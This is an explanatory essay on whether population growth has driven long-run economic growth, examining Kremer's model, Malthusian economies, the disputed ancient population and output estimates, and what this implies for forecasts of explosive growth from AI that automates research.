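# Has population limited economic growth, and could AI remove the limit? The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

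## What does it mean to say that people have limited growth?

Economic growth is the increase, from year to year, in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists disagree about what sets its pace. Some hold that over the long run it has depended on the number of people, because people produce the new ideas that lasting growth comes from. On this view people have been the bottleneck, meaning that adding people would raise growth more than adding land, machines or savings. This matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because machines able to do research would add to the supply of ideas without any rise in births.

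### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Total output is everything an economy produces in a year. Output per person is that amount divided by population, and economists use it as a rough measure of living standards. The two grow at different rates whenever population changes. Total world output grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). World population grew by 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to United Nations figures in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Output per person therefore rose by roughly 2.7%.

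A change can raise output per person without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose a country whose output per person grows at 2% a year expands its universities, and over the following decade the better-trained workforce makes it 10% richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs at about 3% for those ten years and then returns to 2%, but the country keeps the 10% gain. Much of the dispute about population is over whether a given change raises the growth rate permanently or only raises the level of output once.

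A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, gives dates when growth in total world output first passed certain rates. The early dates rest on reconstructions whose reliability economic historians dispute.

| Yearly growth of total world output | When growth first passed this rate | Years to double |
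|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | 2,300 |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | 230 |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | 23 |
| 30% | not so far | 2.6 |

Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* says that total world output now doubles about every 35 years, down from every 100,000 years in remote prehistory. But a doubling time of 35 years corresponds to annual growth of 2%, the rate at which output per person in the United States has grown for the past 150 years. At the International Monetary Fund's growth rates, total world output doubles every 20 to 23 years.

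### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate rises so quickly that the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart early on. If an exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one both rise from 100 to 200 in 32 years, the first stands at 141 after 16 years and the second at 133. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every 32 years, reaching 400 in year 64, 800 in year 96 and 1,600 in year 128. Each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before, so it reaches 400 in year 48, 800 in year 56, 1,600 in year 60 and 3,200 in year 62. The intervals of 32, 16, 8, 4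 and 2 years, continued without end, add up to 64, so the equation gives infinity in year 64.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = aN, where N is the quantity and a is a constant. The simplest hyperbolic case is dN/dt = aN², in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so it doubles when N doubles. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the general form, in which the yearly increase is proportional to N raised to some power greater than one.

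*Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (*Science*, 1960), fitted a hyperbolic curve to some two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population; Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that the equation was meant to illustrate a point.

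World population was doubling about every 30 years when the paper came out. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. But the growth rate peaked in 1963, at a little over 2% a year, and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The population itself stayed close to the formula's curve for longer, until the 1990s according to Shendruk. A growth equation that reaches infinity on some date must stop holding before then, but it doesn't show when that will happen or what kind of growth will follow.

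### Nonrival ideas

If more people share the same farmland, each has less of it, so it is not obvious why a larger population should make anyone richer. Ideas don't have to be divided up in this way, and the economist Paul Romer shared a Nobel prize in 2018 largely for working out why. In *Paul Romer*, a review of that work, Jones (2019) distinguishes rival goods from nonrival ones. A surgeon's hour or a gallon of petrol is rival because one person's use of it leaves less for others. Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, so ideas are nonrival. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe for mixing salts and sugar into water that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Treating one child uses up some salt and sugar, but the recipe can still be used to treat any number of others.

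Increasing returns to scale follow from this. To double the output of a computer factory, a firm can build an identical factory across the street, with the same number of workers and the same materials, without having to invent the computer again. Write output as F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling the ideas as well must then more than double output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

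Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per person. Jones compares adding one computer, which makes one worker more productive, with writing the first spreadsheet program, which can make any number of workers more productive. Similarly, more car workers produce more cars but not more cars per worker, while more researchers produce more ideas, each of which everyone can use. Although nonrivalry makes this technically possible, patents restrict the use of ideas, and societies sometimes lose them, as happened with Roman concrete.

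The population that counts is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach a place, which today means most of the world, so populous countries need not be rich. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but had access to the inventions of at least as many people.

### Malthusian economies

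For most of history, better ideas left people little richer in the long run. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. An economy is Malthusian when higher income leads to more surviving children and the supply of land is fixed, which means each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. When farmers adopt a better plough, income rises for a time, but more children live to adulthood, and the larger population divides the same land into smaller shares until income returns to where it began. Conversely, the Black Death of 1348–1350 killed a large part of Europe's population and left the survivors better off, but income fell again as the population recovered.

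Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, give this a simple mathematical form, in which doubling technology eventually doubles population and leaves income per person unchanged. They tested the prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because population may itself advance technology, they needed differences in technology that population had not caused. They used the date at which each region took up farming, which depended partly on its native wild plants and animals. Places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations. The estimated effects of technology and land on income per person were about a tenth as large as their effects on density, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small size of the estimates is more persuasive than their lack of statistical significance, because income figures for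 the year 1000 are rough enough to hide a modest effect.

In Halperin's chart of English wages, which begins in 1250, wages are also stagnant until the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in Britain around 1750. According to Ashraf and Galor, output per person worldwide has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries. Galor and Weil's *From Malthusian Stagnation to Modern Growth* describes a "post-Malthusian" period between stagnation and modern growth, when income per person rose and population grew faster. The demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates, then stopped higher income from leading to more people.

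### The argument in five steps

Davidson's report contains the whole argument from population to AI. Its steps differ in kind, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. More people have more ideas. This is theory. In Kremer's simplest version each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions.

2. Better ideas once raised population. This is history, at least for the centuries that Ashraf and Galor studied, and it is what the Malthusian mechanism would lead one to expect.

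3. The loop from people to ideas and back to people made growth accelerate. The acceleration is history. In Kremer's table of world population, 170 million people in the year 1 were increasing by about 0.06% a year, 900 million in 1800 by about 0.6%, and 3 billion in 1960 by 2%. The loop as its cause is theory, since something else could have driven the growth rate up while population happened to be rising.

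4. Low birth rates broke the loop. The fall in births is history. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, after which people in the leading economies had fewer children as output rose. It is theory that this is why growth stopped accelerating, though the timing fits: output per person in those economies has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year since 1900.

5. Machines that do research could restore the loop. This is a forecast. Higher output would pay for more AI systems where it once supported more people, and those systems would produce the ideas that raise output further.

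The fifth step depends on the third. If some other cause, such as better institutions, explains why growth sped up in the past, then history offers no precedent for a loop that runs through machines. The forecast would lose some but not all of its support, because Davidson also has an argument that doesn't use ancient data. Most of the models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century yield very fast growth if they are altered so that machines can replace workers almost completely, because an economy can build machines out of its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same conclusion across several families of models, but add that it requires using those models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

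### Which people, and over what period

Whether people are the bottleneck depends on the period considered. Karnofsky's *One Cold Link* quotes a later paper by Jones, which attributes to population growth only 0.3 percentage points of the recent 2% annual growth in American income per person. The rest came mainly from more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of the workforce in research. Over fifty years, then, a government that wanted faster growth would have done better to train more researchers than to encourage larger families.

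Jones nevertheless treats population as the long-run limit, because the other sources of growth run out. The share of people who finish university, or who work in research, cannot rise above 100%. Once those shares stop rising, only the 0.3% from population growth remains. That point may be far off. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in a world of more than 7 billion people, and notes how few inventors are women or come from poor countries. The claim that people limit growth is therefore strongest over centuries. Over decades, the scarce input has been trained researchers, and their number can rise without more births.

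### Explosive growth

The forecast in step five usually includes a number. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of total world output above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's stricter definition, inflation-adjusted output must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 90 the next year, that 50% growth would not count.

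Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply total output almost fourteenfold, which takes about 89 years at 3%. Human population is growing by less than 1% a year, so output per person would rise nearly as much, the opposite of the Malthusian pattern.

Explosive growth is defined only by its speed. An economy that grew at exactly 30% every year would qualify, although its growth would be exponential, with a constant rate and no date at which output becomes infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a route in which technology stands still and output grows by more than 30% a year because AI workers are cheap enough to build in great numbers. A forecast of explosive growth therefore does not have to assume the hyperbolic curve that failed for population.

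*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread use of AI could eventually raise yearly world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

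## Why would more people make technology advance faster?

In *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960), the economist Simon Kuznets set out what extra people might contribute, at a time when most of the literature focused on the burdens they impose. Suppose that 0.05% of any population are geniuses and that another 10% have a clearly above-average talent for finding facts and inventing things (Kuznets meant the percentages only as illustrations). If the extra people get the same schooling and equipment as everyone else, a population twice as large has twice as many people in each group.

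Kuznets expected twice as many inventors to produce more than twice as much knowledge. Discoveries in chemistry help physicists, and discoveries in both fields help physiologists, so a larger group covering more related fields gets more out of each discovery. Creative people also work better around one another, which Kuznets thought was why intellectual progress had come mostly from large cities. He thought diminishing returns were a long way off, because the universe was so much bigger than what anyone knew about it. Kuznets called the argument "venturesome" and pointed out that it assumes a smaller population could not make up the difference by training its people harder. Recent American growth shows that more training can make up the difference over a few decades.

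The economist Julian Simon later turned the intuition into a model. *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size* (Simon, 1980) treats invention as a matter of chance that depends on how many potential inventors there are and how many things around them might prompt an idea. Under assumptions Simon considered economically and psychologically reasonable, a larger labour force again had increasing returns in producing technology.

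### Inventors or necessity

In 1965 Ester Boserup proposed a different link, that people adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed them all. *On Induced Economic Change In Precapitalist Societies* (1982) combined this idea with Malthus's in one growth model, where people could respond to shrinking returns from extra labour by changing how hard they worked. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined the two ideas in a model where growth accelerates because crowding forces better technology, which supports more people, who crowd the land again.

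Kremer kept Lee's loop but explained technological progress by the number of inventors, as Kuznets and Simon had, rather than by need, as Boserup had. If need drives invention, people should put less effort into inventing as they grow richer, but income and the pace of technological change have risen together. This objection is good for the last two centuries but weaker for the long Malthusian period before them, when income hardly rose and farmers may well have changed their methods because they were hungry. How much each mechanism contributed matters for AI because machines that do research would add inventors without adding anyone to feed. If need drove most past innovation, the past is a poor guide to what such machines would do.

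### Kremer's model line by line

Output, Y, depends on the level of technology, A, and on population, p, working a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α

The exponent α lies between zero and one, so doubling the number of people less than doubles output. If α is two thirds, it raises output by 59%. Dividing by population gives output per person, y:

y = A × p^(α−1)

With the same α, doubling the population cuts output per person by about a fifth.

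Population then adjusts until y equals ȳ, the income at which births just balance deaths. Economists often call this subsistence, although it need not be the physical minimum and can differ between countries. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is two thirds the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. (Ashraf and Galor's version has population rising only in proportion to technology, because they define technology as something that multiplies land, where Kremer's multiplies all output.) In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes

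growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

The remaining line describes research. Inventions rise in proportion to population, and each one improves technology by the same percentage. Writing g for research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = g × p

Substituting this into the line before it gives Kremer's result:

growth rate of p = (g/(1−α)) × p

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the simplest case of hyperbolic growth. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) give the example of a rise from 10 million people to 100 million. The population is then ten times larger and grows at ten times the percentage rate, so it adds a hundred times as many people each year. Korotayev and Malkov credit Rein Taagepera with reasoning this way before Kremer did.

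China and India had enormous populations for centuries and, more recently, low research output. Kremer explains this by suggesting that poor people may invent less, so extra people could reduce total invention by making everyone poorer. But the effect would have to be very strong. If α is two thirds, 10% more people lower income by about 3%, and total invention falls only if that loss of income makes each person more than 9% less inventive. Over a long Malthusian period, income doesn't fall at all, because population grows only as technology allows.

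Historians object that p stands for world population although the world was not one society. People in Tasmania or Hawaii in the year 1000 could not have learned anything from inventors in China. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a belt of connected societies from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across which crops, the wheel and ironworking all spread, and that the isolated populations were too small to affect the total. Ironworking crossed the belt in a few centuries, at a time when world population took more than a thousand years to double, so the reply seems adequate for ancient times.

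### Where the equation leads

Kremer estimated g/(1−α) from world population figures going back a million years, and got 0.524 percentage points of yearly population growth for every billion people. If α is two thirds, each billion people improved technology by about 0.17% a year. For 1800, when there were 0.9 billion people, the equation gives population growth of 0.47% a year, compared with 0.58% in Kremer's table. For 1960, with 3.02 billion, it gives 1.6%, compared with 2% in the table.

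The equation can be solved exactly. Because the growth rate is 0.00524 × p, 1/p falls by 0.00524 every year. In 1960, 1/p was 1/3.02, or 0.331, so it reaches zero after 0.331 / 0.00524 = 63 years. The equation therefore breaks down in 2023, when p becomes infinite. The table compares the equation's path with the dates that *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives for each additional billion people.

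| World population | Year according to the equation | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1975 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1985 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1991 | 1999 |
| 12 billion | 2007 | not reached |

Von Foerster and colleagues, who were electrical engineers, had arrived at almost the same equation without any economics in their 1960 doomsday paper. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the more flies there are, the more slowly their number grows. People can talk to each other and cooperate, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and found from 24 historical estimates that it rose almost exactly in proportion. Their curve differed from the estimates by about 7% on average. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years using the evidence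 of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30. Their own date was 13 November 2026, and Kremer's date of 2023 is within their margin of error.

### What the failed date refutes

The predicted day has passed. The margin of error has not run out, but the outcome is already clear because population growth has been slowing for sixty years. The 1960 paper's subtitle said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The paper called for preventing that growth by holding population constant, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate to about half.

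Kremer's simple model is wrong about the date and also about population always growing until income is back at subsistence. Kremer replaced that second assumption with a more realistic one. Families can only grow so fast, so once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income starts to rise. Eventually the demographic transition slows population growth. In the revised model, the curve bends away from infinity because people get richer, without any famine or collapse. But Kremer was writing in 1993, when the slowdown was already in the figures, so allowing for it is little evidence in the model's favor.

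The predicted date proved wrong because people stopped having more children as output rose. It would have been wrong whether or not those people were inventive, so its failure is not evidence against the claim that more people produce more ideas. Growth in total output also slowed less than population growth, as an Open Philanthropy report on long-run growth points out.

The exact year was never reliable. Johansen and Sornette refitted the curve using both population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years, while their simpler fit to population alone gave 2078. Korotayev and Malkov used a different set of estimates, ending in 1973, and got 2014 for population and July 2005 for total world output. Johansen and Sornette interpret such a date as the sign of a coming change of regime, which is reasonable, but the dates span seventy years, too wide a range to be much help in predicting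 when the change will come.

### Adding diminishing returns

In Kremer's research line, an invention improves technology by the same percentage however advanced technology already is. Jones had objected to this, because it implies that growth in technology should have sped up after 1945 as population rose, and it did not. The more general form that Jones proposed is the idea equation:

New technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

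Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ measures duplication. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and below 1 some of them waste effort on the same discoveries. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With λ = 1 and β = 0 this is Kremer's simple version again. With β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve, and with β = 3 it cuts that growth to an eighth.

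Suppose that a fixed share of the population does research, so that L rises in proportion to p. In a Malthusian economy A rises in proportion to p^(1−α), as the line for population shows. Putting both into the idea equation gives

growth rate of A is proportional to p^(λ − β(1−α))

Population grows at 1/(1−α) times this rate, so both growth rates rise with population whenever the exponent is positive, which is to say when

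λ/(1−α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows as population rises. Johansen and Sornette note that any positive exponent, however small, leads to infinity at a finite date.

If λ = 1, β = 1 and α = two thirds, doubling the population doubles the amount of research. But the population could double only because technology had improved by 26%, and with β = 1 each further percentage point of improvement then takes 26% more research. On balance, technology advances 59% faster than before. Diminishing returns weaken the acceleration but don't stop it, because in a Malthusian economy a small improvement in technology leads to a large increase in population.

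### Which parameters fit the record

Population history can't determine λ and β separately. Kremer found that the growth rate of population rose roughly in proportion to population, so the exponent λ − β(1−α) must be about 1. Many pairs of values satisfy that, including λ = 0 and β = −3. With those values, the number of people has no effect on technological progress. Each advance makes the next one easier, and population grows only in response to technology.

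Kremer rejects this on modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with β at −3 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, and it plainly did not. Kremer concedes that β might have been strongly negative until recently and then changed, but finds that less plausible than a theory in which research needs people. That judgment seems right, but if β can change over time, a value measured in the twentieth century may not hold for the Bronze Age.

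To determine both parameters, Kremer added a modern condition. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. If technology grows 2% a year and population grows 1%, then λ/β = 2. Combined with the historical condition and a land share of one third, this gives β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2. A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work, as Kuznets had supposed.

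But the number of researchers has grown much faster than population, so 1% is too low for n. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, take λ/β from recent studies and put it between 0.2 and 0.5, far below Kremer's 2. Even with λ/β at 0.5, repeating Kremer's calculation gives β = 6 and λ = 3, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by eight, which is hard to believe. If λ/β is one third or less, no positive values of β and λ fit.

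### The share of land

These awkward results depend on the assumption that land receives a third of all income. In the model, land is the only input that cannot grow, and its share of output is 1−α. The condition for acceleration is therefore that λ divided by land's share exceeds β.

Kremer called one third a generous estimate of land's share, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had some activity outside farming. In a second version, Kremer added capital, such as tools and buildings, which a growing population can make more of. The shares became 60% for labour, 30% for capital and 10% for land. Adding capital does not change the condition itself, and the threshold for β rises only because land's share is smaller.

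With λ = 1, the range in Eden and Kuruc corresponds to β between 2 and 5, and most modern estimates are near 3. The table shows how the population growth rate changes each time population doubles.

| Land's share of income | Threshold for β | If β = 2 | If β = 3 | If β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 | rises 26% | unchanged | falls 37% |
| One tenth | 10 | rises 74% | rises 62% | rises 41% |

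With a land share of one third, growth in the model can accelerate, hold steady or slow down, depending on where β falls within the range of current estimates. With a share of one tenth, growth accelerates across that whole range. At this lower share and λ/β = 0.5, the calculation that gave λ = 3 instead gives reasonable values of β = 2.5 and λ = 1.25.

The same comparison determines whether a larger population would make people richer today. Eden and Kuruc consider a world whose population has stopped changing and in which people forget some ideas over time, so technology settles at the level where new ideas just replace lost ones. More people then raise long-run income per person if λ/β is larger than the share of income that goes to natural resources. They put this share at 2% to 8%, with no upward trend since 1970 even though world population has doubled, and calculate that a population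 1% larger would have income per person 0.17% to 0.8% higher. λ/β comfortably exceeds the resource share because land matters little in today's economy. Land mattered much more in farming societies, but nobody has measured its share of income in 5000 BCE, and Kremer's figure of one tenth was an illustration.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, likewise found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data, and that the answer depends on how the parameter is estimated. Garfinkel also suspects, from some reading in the history of agriculture, that the model overstates how much of early growth came from innovation. Kremer mentions that settling new land could have raised early populations without any new ideas. A model with fixed land leaves out this possibility.

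Kremer's model shows, with few assumptions, that more people and better technology could have driven each other upwards. But acceleration follows only if the land share is well below one third or β was lower in the past than it is now, and the main reason to believe either is that growth appears to have accelerated.

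## Did growth speed up steadily through history, or in a few jumps?

If population drove growth in the way Kremer's model describes, growth should have sped up gradually over thousands of years. If growth was instead slow and constant until it jumped around the Industrial Revolution, the jump would need some other explanation, and AI would have no long-running trend to resume. Everyone in this debate agrees that growth is far faster now than it was in 5000 BCE. They disagree about how it changed in between, and the evidence for that period is poor.

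### Kremer's regressions

Kremer divided the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods, the earliest 700,000 years long and the latest ten. For each period, he compared the world's population at the start with the average yearly population growth rate over the period. If technology advanced at a pace unrelated to population, growth should be no faster in periods with more people. If the simple model is right, growth plotted against population should follow a straight line through zero.

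When growth rates are plotted against population, the points lie close to a straight line. Kremer put its slope at 0.52 percentage points per billion people. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). Kremer repeated the test in several ways, including with three other sets of population estimates.

| Estimates used | Periods | Extra yearly growth per billion people (percentage points) | R² |
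|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates, since one million BCE | 37 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| The same, giving longer periods more weight | 37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Main estimates, since 200 BCE | 27 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Since 200 BCE, in periods of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The slope is steeper with 200-year periods because the regression uses the population at the start of each period, and growth speeds up within the period. Kremer also found positive slopes for Europe, China and India separately, although in China population accounted for only 30% of the variation.

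The R² of 0.92 mostly reflects a contrast between recent times and everything earlier. In Kremer's table, population grew by more than 0.8% a year in every period from 1875 onwards and by less than 0.6% in every earlier period. Garfinkel points out that an invented history with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards would also show growth rising with population. Such a jump should leave successive periods on the same side of the fitted line. The usual statistic for checking this is about 2 without the pattern, and Kremer's was 1.1. Kremer thought a break around 200 BCE might be the reason.

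Kremer also ran the test on longer and longer stretches of history. When all periods count equally, the relation is statistically significant from 4000 BCE until the Roman Empire began to decline in the second century. It returns in 1000 and 1100, then disappears for three periods because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. After 1500 it holds except between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China. When longer periods are weighted more heavily, it holds throughout.

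Between 1000 and 200 BCE the world's population rose from 50 million to 150 million, about 0.14% a year. Between the years 1 and 800 it rose from 170 million to 220 million, about 0.03% a year, so a larger population grew at about a quarter of the earlier rate. Kremer treats such slowdowns as shocks that average out over longer spans. By his averages, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

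The departure after 1960 reflects the demographic transition. For the 1980s, the line gives population growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual figure was 1.8%. Kremer detected this break only without the weights, which is unsurprising because just two periods come after it. He found no break at 1800 in the full record but could find one after dropping the data since 1960. He suggested that research might have become more productive around 1800, which is close to what those who believe in a sudden transition say happened.

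### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History*, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), and used United Nations figures from 1920 onwards. For dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates based mainly on written records, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. They admitted to occasionally pulling numbers "out of the sky" (quoted in Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

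As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. These estimates make up seven of Kremer's 38 population figures and cover most of the history of farming.

The figures before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who multiplied a guess at population density by the area people inhabited. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about one million people. The economist Robin Hanson later preferred newer estimates, including a figure of half a million people for the period between one million and 500,000 BCE. But Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), notes that the density and area behind that figure give 9.65 million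 when multiplied. Another of the newer estimates is based on genetics. It measures the breeding population that today's people descend from, which can be much smaller than the total population at the time.

Kremer's three alternative data sets are less reassuring than their high R² values suggest. Roodman explains that demographers have copied and adjusted one another's figures for a century, so published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. Agreement between the totals is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

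In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls McEvedy and Jones's population figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries, and considers many later ones no better. Research that relies on them also misses what historians have learned since the figures were published in 1978. These problems matter most for studies that compare countries. World totals are somewhat more reliable, because errors in different countries partly cancel and because China and the Roman Empire, which held censuses, had a large share of the world's people.

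Kremer argues that random errors in the population estimates would hide the relation between population and growth, not create it. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what the model predicts. This is correct for random errors, but errors that follow from the estimator's own theory of history could work in either direction. Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones believed that population surged after great inventions and then levelled off, which would make their estimates less likely to show a smooth acceleration.

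Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's essay, noted how much the apparent acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's estimate of 170 million implies that growth rose from 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years before that date to 0.061% a year in the fifteen centuries after it. If the population was 255 million, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. That figure is 50% higher than Kremer's, well within the margin of error of 75% either way that Roodman cites from a database built for climate research.

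### Estimates of total output

Figures for total output come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated output for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and a series of later dates. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended the record to one million BCE. He observed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with $1,165 more output per person. He then applied the same ratio to Kremer's population figures for earlier times.

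Roodman objects that the ratio comes from a time when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, and may not hold for people still living in one. Later estimates also contradict it. De Long's method had output per person rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall, from $467 to $453. De Long also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, but didn't adjust earlier centuries in the same way, which makes the modern acceleration look sharper.

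Roodman used Maddison's figures to build a different series. For 10,000 BCE, it multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each to get a world output of $1.6 billion. From then until the year 1, output per person rises by 17% while population rises more than fortyfold. The ancient output figures are therefore little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant number, so they can't serve as a separate check on the population figures. The series also shows output per person falling after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe grew richer.

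### Radiocarbon dates and Chinese records

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, bones and other remains. They use the number of remains from each period, corrected for the gradual loss of older ones, as a rough measure of how many people lived in a region. Garfinkel reviewed these studies and found that most of their graphs show a large, concentrated burst of growth, often followed by a level or falling population. The archaeologists usually link the burst to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around the burst, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500, when the world had many times more people. This fits a one-off change better than a growth rate that rises steadily with population.

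Garfinkel read the published graphs without reanalysing the data, and thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon counts are useless for this purpose. Christiano trusted the counts less. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so the count can jump without a jump in population. Christiano also pointed out that simulations of growth with random shocks but no breaks produce similar bursts. The bursts also came at different times in different places, so world population could have risen fairly smoothly while each region had its own jump.

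China has the best written record. Christiano thought its population series was the only one that could count as evidence by itself, and that steady acceleration fit it well enough, allowing for noise. The noise is large. By McEvedy and Jones's estimates, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, then fell from 115 million to 86 million over the next century. It fell again from 160 million in 1600 to 140 million in 1650. Garfinkel attributes its very fast growth in the eighteenth century largely to expanding trade and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. So even a well-documented surge in population does not necessarily mean that people were inventing things faster.

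### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of parts that each grow exponentially. Suppose one part of an economy has an output of 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while another has an output of 1 and doubles every 15 years. For a long time the small part hardly affects the total, but after about 150 years it overtakes the large one. The growth rate of the whole economy rises from below 0.1% a year towards nearly 5%, even though each part's growth rate stays constant.

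Hanson fitted two models to De Long's output series, with its earliest figures replaced. The first is the simple sum. The second adds a number for each transition, which sets how gradual or abrupt the transition is, depending on whether the old and new activities help each other or compete.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
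| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode in the simple sum matches no recognised era. Hanson added it because the transition from farming to industry was too slow to fit with a sum of three terms. In the flexible version, farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry emerged gradually alongside farming and each helped the other. Both versions miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

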